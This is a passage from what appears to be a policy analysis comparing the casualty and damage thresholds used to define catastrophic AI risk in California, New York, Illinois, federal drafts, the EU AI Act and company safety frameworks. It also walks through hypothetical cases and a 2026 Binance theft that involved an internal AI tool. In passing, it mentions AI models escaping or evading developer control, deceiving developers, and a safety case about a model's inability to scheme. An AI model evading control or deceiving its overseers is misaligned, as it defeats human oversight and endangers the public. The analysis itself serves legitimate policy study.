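New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a higher threshold. The version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. An earlier New York State Senate text had the same figures.

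Like SB 1047, this version would have restricted releases. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to report incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt.

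In 2026, the legislature repealed this text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new definition of catastrophic risk drops the threshold of 100 people and uses California's figures and almost the same wording. The monetary threshold changed from at least $1 billion to more than $1 billion.

The new definition also covers more harm inflicted by third persons. Under the original, such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the third person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described this as a narrower standard than California's. Under the new text, it is enough that the developer would "materially contribute" to the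 harm, so a developer has to consider more of the ways other people might misuse its model.

The RAISE Act that takes effect in January drops the original's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk and cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, legislators lowered the casualty threshold and weakened the consequences. The original required a judgement about whether the risk of 100 casualties was reasonable, whereas the final law requires developers to explain how they handle the risk of more than 50.

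New York is still stricter than California on timing, giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before operating a frontier model in New York. The office will publish a yearly report from 2028, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the severity threshold.

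### Illinois and its audits

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state to require independent safety audits. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

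The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. The engrossed Illinois bill, as amended in the Senate, sets the same maximum fines as New York and makes failure to obtain an audit a violation.

The audits strengthen the law but do not add a limit on risk. An auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. A developer could pass by following a framework that commits it to very little. The auditor does not have to judge whether the remaining chance of more than 50 casualties is acceptable.

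Another, similarly named Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), uses a severity threshold for almost the opposite purpose. It would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", which begin at 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify for this protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model.

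A higher threshold in this bill would be worse for developers, because the liability protection would cover fewer disasters. Oddly, if a model helped someone build a chemical weapon that killed 90 people, their families could sue the developer under the ordinary rules, but a developer that met the bill's conditions would not be liable if the weapon killed 110.

### Federal proposals

Roll Call (2026) reported in June that a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the draft also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define such risk and, like the state laws, counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

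The federal draft follows the three state laws closely and would use the same severity threshold, but its penalties are stronger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts them at up to $1 million per day. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it "the best federal frontier AI safety framework yet proposed" but judged that overriding so many state laws would make it harmful on balance.

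A second federal bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026), begins its definitions with "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". None of the three state laws defines a similar term. Under those laws, developers must describe their safeguards but can decide for themselves how much protection is enough.

The American thresholds compare as follows. All of them except SB 1047's count people killed or seriously injured.

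| Bill or law | Status | People | Damage | What the threshold helps trigger | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, for some dangers | Ban on release at unreasonable risk; safety protocol; audits; incident reports in 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| California SB 53, July 2025 | Later amended | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Safety protocol; model reports; incident reports in 15 days | Not specified |
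| California SB 53, final | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Framework; model reports; incident reports in 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Replaced in 2026 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Ban on release at unreasonable risk; safety protocol; incident reports in 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Framework; model reports; incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
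| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Framework; model reports; audits; incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Protection from liability | None tied to the threshold |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Framework; model reports; incident reports | $1 million per day |

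### The European Union's definition without a number

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a risk is systemic if it arises specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition gives no figure for deaths or financial losses.

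High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations has them, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, based on criteria such as its number of users. The Act presumes that a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market.

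Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The EU and the American laws both use computation to decide which models to regulate, but they differ in which risks a developer must then address. In California, a developer can set aside any danger that could not plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property in one incident. In the EU, it must also consider harms that can't be measured in deaths. For example, a model that helped a foreign government manipulate voters across several countries might severely damage democracy without killing anyone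 or destroying property.

The EU also avoids a sharp cutoff between 50 casualties and 51, because its definition of a serious incident includes one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death. A developer whose chatbot helped someone kill 40 people with a chemical weapon would therefore have to report the attack in the EU, but apparently not in California.

The drawback is that people can interpret "significant" very differently. One developer might prepare for attacks that could kill dozens of people and another only for attacks that could kill thousands, and each could argue that it had covered the significant risks. The Commission can challenge a developer's judgement, but the Act contains no figure it can cite. The definition also doesn't settle how much systemic risk is acceptable, which the EU's code of practice leaves largely to developers' own criteria.

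Another weakness is that high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent will be just as dangerous in five years, but by then it may be far behind the frontier. The presumption based on computation would probably keep it within the rules for a while, but the Commission can change that threshold as technology advances. If the Commission raised it to track the frontier, older models could fall outside the rules without having become any safer. California's threshold of 50 casualties does not depend on the frontier, but the state's limit on computation could create the same gap if legislators raised it.

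## How the numbers were chosen and what they imply

The Anthropic and OpenAI policies that set severity thresholds contain no calculation to support the figures, and neither do the two committee analyses of California's SB 53. The few reasons on record explain why a threshold should be high, but not why it should be 50 people, 100 people or thousands. The figures probably began as round numbers that conveyed a rough sense of scale, and later authors borrowed them.

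### Reasons on the record

The most direct explanation of California's figures is a single sentence from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In July 2025, when the bill's threshold was still more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, the committee wrote that this "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason to leave out small incidents, but it would support a threshold of 500 people just as well. In September, the committee repeated much of the passage with 50 in place of 100 and left out the sentence about a high threshold, without explaining either change.

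Both analyses present the definition as a response to advice from the experts Governor Newsom had convened. The experts recommended focusing on marginal risk, measured against earlier technologies such as search engines. This advice helps a legislature decide which kinds of danger to cover, but a legislature can't derive a death threshold from it, because a model can add to the risk of an attack that kills 20 people as well as one that kills 2,000.

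The committee noted that the bill's limit of 10²⁶ operations matched one in SB 1047, and that Anthropic had recently mentioned a revenue threshold of $100 million, the figure the bill was about to adopt. It gave no comparable source for the thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion.

The lower figure of 50 does not seem to have been controversial. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic paraphrased the threshold as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Three business groups objected to the revenue threshold, the reporting deadlines and the fines, but the parts of their letter that the committee printed do not mention the number of casualties.

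The companies gave even less explanation for their numbers. Anthropic offered its 2023 figures as examples, and OpenAI said only that it wanted the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how one group of outside reviewers chose a numerical threshold. They were reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. The argument depended on the term "severe harm", which the company had not defined, so the reviewers looked for definitions elsewhere. They found New York's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority on which "severe" means 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds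 in losses. They settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion.

The reviewers combined two existing standards without saying why they preferred the British number of deaths to New York's. This was reasonable for people who needed a working definition, but it leaves whoever wrote the British scale to explain why 100 is the right number.

### Where the figures may have come from

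The companies' figures closely resemble an example that researchers had published a few months earlier. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described extreme risks as those involving, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. Its co-authors included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. Anthropic's first policy, published that September, used the same range of financial damage but thousands of deaths instead of tens of thousands. OpenAI used the same financial range in December.

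The dates and the shared authors make it likely, but not certain, that the companies borrowed their figures from Shevlane and colleagues, who did not derive theirs either. Shevlane and colleagues also offered an alternative that needs no number, which was to judge a disaster by how badly it disrupts the social and political order, for example by starting a war between states. The companies' 2023 definitions used similar figures but not this alternative.

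California's figures may have come from New York. The New York legislature passed its original RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion, and SB 53 had nearly the same threshold by 8 July. The committee that compared the two bills noted that they defined risks similarly, but did not say that one had copied the other.

The later cut to 50 is harder to explain. Supporters may have won it in exchange for accepting the many amendments that weakened the bill. Legislators may also have decided that a law requiring little more than disclosure could apply at a lower level of harm. Neither committee analysis contains evidence for either explanation.

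The $1 billion figure also has an older official precedent. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) led an assessment of the gravest threats to the country and set a minimum size for each type of event it included. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that a hurricane, flood or earthquake counted if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, while a cyberattack on data had to cause at least $1 billion. DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) attributes these minimums to expert judgement and available data, so DHS does not seem to have calculated the figure either.

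There is no evidence that California's legislators used the assessment. If they did, they did not adjust for inflation, which Stix and colleagues estimate had raised the equivalent sum to about $1.4 billion.

### The 2008 yardstick

Researchers tried to quantify catastrophes long before AI companies did. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) is a collection of essays on dangers such as pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. It says that a disaster causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, would not count as a global catastrophe, but one causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would count even if it spared some regions.

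Bostrom and Cirkovic called the definition "vague" for disasters between these points and saw no need for a precise cutoff. That was acceptable in a book introducing a field of research, where nothing depended on whether a disaster with 200,000 deaths qualified. A law that fines companies for failing to report an incident needs a clearer boundary.

The book considered 10,000 deaths too few for a global catastrophe, and that is 200 times the state laws' threshold of 50 people. The laws aren't wrong to set a lower threshold, since a state has good reason to care about a disaster in one city, while a global catastrophe must by definition affect much of the world. But "catastrophic risk" in state law means something very different from "global catastrophic risk" in the research literature.

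OpenAI's 2025 threshold is below the 2008 book's lower reference point for deaths but above it for money. Its "thousands" of deaths are fewer than 10,000, so an event could be severe under the company's policy and clearly too small for the book's definition. Its "hundreds of billions" of dollars are at least ten times the book's lower figure of $10 billion and fall in the range the book leaves undefined. This raises the question of how a threshold's death and dollar figures relate to each other.

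### Dollars per death

Most of the thresholds pair a number of people with a sum of money. If the two are meant to be equally bad, dividing the money by the number of deaths gives the damage equivalent to one death under that threshold. The table uses the lowest values that fit the wording, so "thousands" becomes 1,000 and "hundreds of billions" becomes $100 billion. Reading them as 2,000 and $200 billion gives the same ratio.

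| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, final | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI; SB 53 in July 2025; New York's original RAISE Act | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Anthropic, 2023; OpenAI, 2025 | 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Shevlane and colleagues | 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, lower point | 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million |
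| Bostrom and Cirkovic, upper point | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |

These numbers can be compared with the value of a statistical life, the amount a US agency treats as worth spending to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $13.7 million in 2024 dollars, and the Environmental Protection Agency's standard value is about $11.5 million after adjusting for inflation. Such values reflect what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average.

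By this measure, the two halves of the state laws' threshold are fairly well matched. Fifty deaths correspond to $685 million, about two-thirds of the laws' $1 billion, and the earlier threshold of 100 people corresponds to $1.37 billion. The official value therefore lies between the laws' ratios before and after California's change, which were $10 million and $20 million per person. The match is probably a coincidence, because legislators trying to keep the halves equivalent would have cut the $1 billion when they halved the number of people.

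The figures Anthropic used in 2023 and OpenAI adopted in 2025 are much less balanced. At the Department of Transportation's value per life, 1,000 deaths correspond to $13.7 billion, but the financial threshold is at least $100 billion. The imbalance would matter most for cyberattacks, which usually cause financial losses and seldom kill anyone. An attack that caused $50 billion in damage would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although the department would value preventing it as much as saving more than 3,600 lives.

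The 2008 figures err in the other direction, at $1 million per death when the Department of Transportation was using $5.8 million. However, Bostrom and Cirkovic were describing global disasters, and economists generally use lower values for poorer countries, where people have less money to spend on safety.

### Problems with the calculation

The calculation assumes that "or" joins two equally bad outcomes, but the people who set a threshold may have had separate reasons for each half. A legislature might want to know about any attack that kills dozens of people, and also want to exclude the many cyberattacks that cost a few million dollars. Neither aim requires it to assign a dollar value to a life. DHS avoided the problem in 2011 by setting the minimum in economic losses for some types of event and in deaths, injuries or illnesses for others.

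The state laws also provide no way to add casualties and property damage together. An attack that killed 49 people, injured nobody else and destroyed $990 million in property would fall just short of both thresholds, even though its total cost would be about $1.66 billion if each death is valued at $13.7 million.

Injuries weaken the comparison further, because California's threshold counts a serious injury the same as a death. The Department of Transportation values preventing an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5% of the value of preventing a death. At that rate, 51 serious injuries, enough to exceed the threshold, correspond to $73 million, less than a tenth of the law's financial figure. The British scale gives injuries much less weight, since it takes thousands of casualties to match 101 deaths.

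The companies' figures are also too imprecise to give a reliable ratio. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls OpenAI's definition "still vague". "Thousands" could mean 1,000 to 9,999, and "hundreds of billions" could mean $100 billion to $999 billion, so the damage per death could be as low as $10 million or as high as $1 billion. The official US value is near the bottom of this range, so the figures don't prove that either company undervalued financial harm.

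A graded scale would reduce this vagueness. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, extending to 10 million, with similar bands for property damage. A developer using this scale would have to place each kind of disaster in a band, and outsiders could see which bands it treated as equivalent. The paper also warns that the choice of measure affects the result, because people might accept different risks if they measured quality of life instead of lives lost.

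Estimates of a disaster's financial cost can also omit most of what people would regard as the loss. Stix and colleagues used economic impact to compare scenarios in which humans lose control of AI systems. They placed human extinction at the top of their scale, at about $550 trillion. That is roughly $70,000 for each person alive today, about one two-hundredth of the official US value of a life. Comparing disasters by such estimates alone would give very little weight to the deaths.

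### The thresholds and past disasters

Four disasters show how far apart the thresholds are. AI caused none of them, and the comparison considers only their size and ignores the other conditions in a law or policy.

| Event | Deaths | Estimated cost | California: more than 50 people or $1 billion | OpenAI, 2025: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 2,977, excluding the hijackers | $33–36 billion in New York City by June 2002 | Exceeds both figures | Reaches the figure for people |
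| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 1,392 | $125 billion at the time | Exceeds both figures | Borderline |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | None known | $10 billion | Exceeds the financial figure | Reaches neither figure |
| COVID-19 pandemic | About 7 million reported | Nearly $14 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024 | Exceeds both figures | Reaches both figures |

The estimate for the September 2001 attacks comes from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who counted property damage, cleanup and lost earnings. The attacks qualify as severe under OpenAI's definition because of the number of people killed. The physical destruction alone would have fallen far short of the company's financial threshold.

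Katrina is harder to classify. The US National Hurricane Center currently counts 1,392 deaths, which is more than one thousand but not clearly "thousands", though grave injuries might make up the difference. The cost of $125 billion is below two hundred billion, but it comes to about $200 billion in 2024 dollars. Whether the hurricane reaches OpenAI's financial threshold may therefore depend on whether the company adjusts for inflation, which its policy does not specify.

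NotPetya shows most clearly how high the companies' financial threshold is. Russian military hackers released the malware in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, shutting down ports and factories. In 2018, the White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Its estimated cost of $10 billion is ten times California's figure, but it would take 20 such attacks to reach $200 billion. Taken literally, OpenAI's financial threshold would therefore cover only cyberattacks far worse than NotPetya. Bostrom and Cirkovic considered the same amount of damage, $10 billion, too small for a global catastrophe.

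COVID-19 is the only one of the four that clearly reaches the scale of the 2008 definition. Reported deaths are somewhat below 10 million, but the World Health Organization's estimate of the true toll is above that number. The International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output is also above $10 trillion.

Published scenarios about losing control of AI also tend to involve much more damage than the state laws' threshold. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, 12 of them specific enough for a cost estimate. The least costly of the 12 came to about $30 billion, 30 times California's figure, and four ended in human extinction. The sample is small and leaves out scenarios whose costs nobody could estimate, but it suggests that the threshold covers all the disasters researchers have described in most detail, as well as many smaller ones.

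### Whether 50 casualties is too low

The main objection to calling a threshold of 50 casualties "catastrophic" is that it covers disasters on the scale of a bad industrial accident. In 1978, scaffolding collapsed at a power station under construction in Willow Island, West Virginia, and killed 51 workers, just enough to exceed California's threshold. In 2005, an explosion at a refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. An AI-related incident of that size would exceed the threshold if at least 36 of the injuries were serious. Neither accident threatened the country, and few people outside the affected towns and industries remember them.

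Many readers expect "catastrophic" to mean something larger than SB 53's figures. A Vox article from September 2025, reposted as QOSHE's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), introduced the risks covered by the law as disasters that could plausibly threaten human civilisation, then gave the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. On the British scale that the DeepMind reviewers used, 51 deaths would not count as "severe". A low figure could also lead developers to spend time documenting many moderate dangers and give less attention to the few that could kill millions.

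But very few workplace accidents in the United States have killed more than 50 people since Willow Island. The comparison is fairer when it includes serious injuries, as California's law does, but it still involves some of the worst accidents in decades. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, describes "fifty deaths or a billion dollars" as a high threshold and lists it among the limits on the law's protection for employees who report dangers.

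Whether the figure is too low also depends on what it triggers. A law that banned any model with an unreasonable risk of 50 casualties could keep useful products off the market, so legislators would need strong reasons to choose such a low number. By contrast, SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe and assess risks. The Wharton School's *Developments in Accountable AI* calls the law "preventive, not punitive" because it aims to reduce the risk of catastrophes before they happen. A low threshold makes sense for that purpose because small and large attacks require many of the same abilities, and a developer that looks only for the larger ones could miss early signs of both.

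The extra burden on developers also appears small, since OpenAI barely changed its capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks when it adopted the figure of 50 deaths.

The argument that a warning system needs a low trigger is a less convincing defense of the 50-victim threshold when it is applied to incident reports. The committee wrote in September 2025 that reporting should help officials deal with harms "before escalating into catastrophes". But a developer has to report ordinary misuse only after the harm has exceeded the threshold, and by then what the law defines as a catastrophe has already happened, so 50 is too high for this purpose. The parts of SB 53 that could provide an early warning, such as the duties to report loss of control and deception by a model, do not depend on that number of victims.

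## Which harms count toward the figure

However large a harm is, it counts toward a severity threshold only if it meets certain other conditions. California's SB 53 counts casualties and losses only if they arise from a single incident, an AI model materially contributed to them, and the model behaved in one of three ways the law lists. The law also excludes some harms outright, and company policies add their own conditions.

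Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), mass casualties or losses count toward a catastrophic risk only if they come from an incident involving expert help with weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. A model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. Some summaries obscure this. The Future of Privacy Forum lists mass casualties and the three kinds of incident as four alternatives, as if any one of them were a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording as SB 53, so the same questions arise there.

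### One incident or many

The harm must arise from "a single incident", a phrase that the law does not define. If AI models defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, twice California's figure, and theft by deception is on the law's list. But each fraud would cause only one fifty-thousandth of the required loss. If unconnected criminals ran the frauds, nobody could plausibly call them a single incident.

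The answer is less obvious if one model ran all the frauds as an automated campaign. California's attorney general could compare the campaign to a computer virus, which most people regard as one attack even when it damages thousands of companies. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes, which would help that argument. A developer could reply that the model deceived each victim separately and that lawmakers could have chosen broader wording. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the financial threshold in California's vetoed 2024 bill as $500 million in damages from "related incidents". The developer probably has the better case, because the word "single" would exclude very little if it covered a campaign against 100,000 people.

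The law applies the same condition to incident reports and risk assessments, but it suits incident reports better. A developer can hardly report a catastrophe made up of frauds it doesn't know about. Before releasing a model, however, it could estimate total losses from fraud at least as well as losses from one enormous cyberattack, because fraud is common enough to produce statistics.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require severe harm to come from a single incident. In principle, the company could add the frauds together, but it would take five million of them to reach $100 billion. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework copies California's single-incident condition.

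### How much the model must contribute

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, counted only devastation that a model "directly caused" and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Lawyers call the second condition a but-for test. SB 53 requires only that a developer's development, storage, use or release of a model "materially contribute" to the harm.

The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a skilled group could make a nerve agent in a year on its own, or in ten months with a model's help. The deaths from its attack would have occurred anyway, only later, so they don't count under Anthropic's test. They count under California's if the two months saved are "material", another word the law leaves undefined.

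The difference between the two tests grows as more companies offer similar models. Suppose the group consulted two companies' models and either could have supplied all the help it needed. The attack would still have happened if one of the models had been unavailable, so under a strict but-for test neither model caused the deaths, and each developer could argue that the other's model would have been enough. Under California's SB 53, both may have contributed. California's test is better when many capable models are available, though it leads to more argument about small contributions.

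OpenAI uses a less strict version of Anthropic's old test. One of its five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely is that the harm be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with older tools. A type of attack that was already possible can therefore qualify if AI makes it much cheaper or lets beginners carry it out.

### The listed conduct

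SB 53 counts an incident only if a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

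*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes these as help with such weapons, "autonomous crime" and loss of control.

The list leaves out conventional weapons. If a model gave terrorists expert advice on building a truck bomb and they killed 200 people with it, the attack would not count, because the bomb is a conventional weapon and people, rather than the model, committed the murders.

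The law also leaves out cyberattacks in which people use AI as an assistant. If the Russian hackers behind the NotPetya malware had written it with a model's help and released it themselves, the $10 billion in damage would probably not have counted. The law does not specify how much supervision is "meaningful". A hacker who approves each step clearly supervises the model, but one who gives it a target and leaves it to run for a week probably does not, even though giving the order was a kind of intervention.

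OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is broader on this point. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it automates the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities, whether or not a person then directs the attack.

Most accidents fall outside California's list too. If a model managing a chemical plant made an error that killed 100 people, it would not necessarily have evaded anyone's control, and an unintentional error would not count as murder. The legislature's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but the definition covers only some risks of each kind.

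### Public information and government activity

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that a model provides if people can find that information "in a substantially similar form" outside a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. Legislators added this exclusion late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

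The exclusion is sensible when a model repeats a recipe from a library book, but it is harder to apply when the model gathers steps from forty scientific papers, puts them in order and explains why a beginner's first attempt failed. Even if every fact is public, no public source contains anything like the full answer. A developer that interpreted "substantially similar form" broadly could exclude much of the help that makes a model dangerous.

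OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places gathering public information, and even some step-by-step guidance, in its lowest tier for weapons risks. Help reaches the second tier when, for example, it resembles direct interaction with an expert and would be difficult for a non-specialist to get from the internet or manuals. This tests how hard the information is to obtain, which seems closer to the real danger than whether a similar text exists.

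A developer cannot rely on California's exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same instructions, since the public source must be something other than a foundation model. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies once someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a website. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply to an attack that a model carries out itself using well-known techniques.

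A second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the US military lawfully used a model to destroy $2 billion of an enemy's computer systems, the risk of that damage would not count. No similar exclusion covers state or foreign governments, or federal agencies that break the law.

A third exclusion covers harm a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion appears redundant because the definition already requires a material contribution.

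The duty to assess catastrophic risk applies only to models above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law's employee protections have no such threshold, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models even though the company does not have to assess that risk.

### Seven cases

The table applies these conditions to seven invented cases. Each assumes that the model is large enough for the law to cover.

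| Case | Exceeds the figure? | Counts in California? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models run 100,000 frauds of $20,000 each | Yes, in total | Probably not | No single incident |
| A chemical attack with expert AI help kills 40 people and causes $900 million in damage | No | No | Falls short on both casualties and damage |
| A similar attack seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody | Yes | Yes | Serious injuries count like deaths |
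| A model helps terrorists build a conventional bomb that kills 200 people | Yes | No | Not on the list of conduct |
| Hackers use a model to write malware, then cause $10 billion in damage with it | Yes | Probably not | People directed the attack |
| A model repeats a public recipe for a poison gas, and the gas kills 80 people | Yes | No | Public information |
| A model's bad advice causes 5,000 scattered deaths in a year | Yes | No | No single incident or listed conduct |

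The attack with 40 deaths does more harm than the one with 60 injuries by almost any measure, yet only the second counts. The first would also count if 11 of its survivors had serious injuries, bringing its casualties to 51. The law does not define a serious injury, so a developer's duty to report could depend on whether a broken arm qualifies.

The bomb's harm is four times California's figure and the malware's is ten times, but neither would count even if it were a hundred times the figure.

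### The Binance theft

A theft tested the definition in October 2026, when hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they lured a second engineer into interviews for a job at a fake company and sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over systems belonging to two developers of its wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.

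The loss easily exceeds $1 billion. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should include cryptocurrency. The July draft, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered "damage to rights in money or property", while the final law also mentions loss, which describes a theft better. The law does not specify whether to subtract money that the victim recovers. Binance reported that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, which leaves about $3.45 billion, still above $1 billion. Binance had also replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). If it used its own money, it shifted the loss from its customers to itself.

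The theft was probably a single incident, because one group robbed one company in one operation, although Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the preparation took five months and the withdrawals lasted nearly four hours.

Constantin describes the software only as an internal AI tool, so it is unknown whether the law covers the model. If the tool ran on a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, the theft falls outside the definition.

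The tool's contribution is also hard to judge. It helped the hackers with an important step, getting from one engineer's computer to the systems of two others, but they may have managed this without AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports a security expert's view that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, but this doesn't show how much difference they made. The theft would count under Anthropic's 2023 test only if it would have failed without the tool, and under California's only if the tool's help was material, which depends on how much of the work it did.

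The list of conduct is the biggest obstacle to counting the harm from this attack. The tool did not help make a weapon. Theft and cyberattacks are on the list, but only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people planned and ran this attack. One could argue that Binance, the tool's rightful user, had no oversight of it on 20 October. The law does not specify whose oversight matters, but the clause seems to be about AI acting alone, and the hackers were presumably directing the tool.

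That leaves the third kind of conduct, evading the control of the developer or user. This clause probably does not apply if the tool simply followed the instructions of whoever was logged in. The tool did leave Binance's control in some sense, but "evading" most naturally describes something the model does, such as ignoring instructions or escaping restrictions, rather than someone else taking control of it. The clause would be more likely to apply if the model had broken through limits its developer had set.

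None of the exclusions seems to help the developer. The hackers used the tool to gain access, not just to look up public facts. The exclusion for government activity covers only the US government, so it would not apply even if the FBI is right that a North Korean group was responsible, which North Korea denies.

If the theft did count, the model's developer would have to report it, not Binance, unless Binance had trained a frontier model itself. The law's other categories of reportable incident would not apply, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign that the model was deceiving its developer. On the known facts, a theft of more than six times California's figure would probably not be reportable, mainly because people directed it. That conclusion could change depending on which model the tool used, how much it did without instructions, and whether it bypassed any controls.

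### Harms that build up slowly

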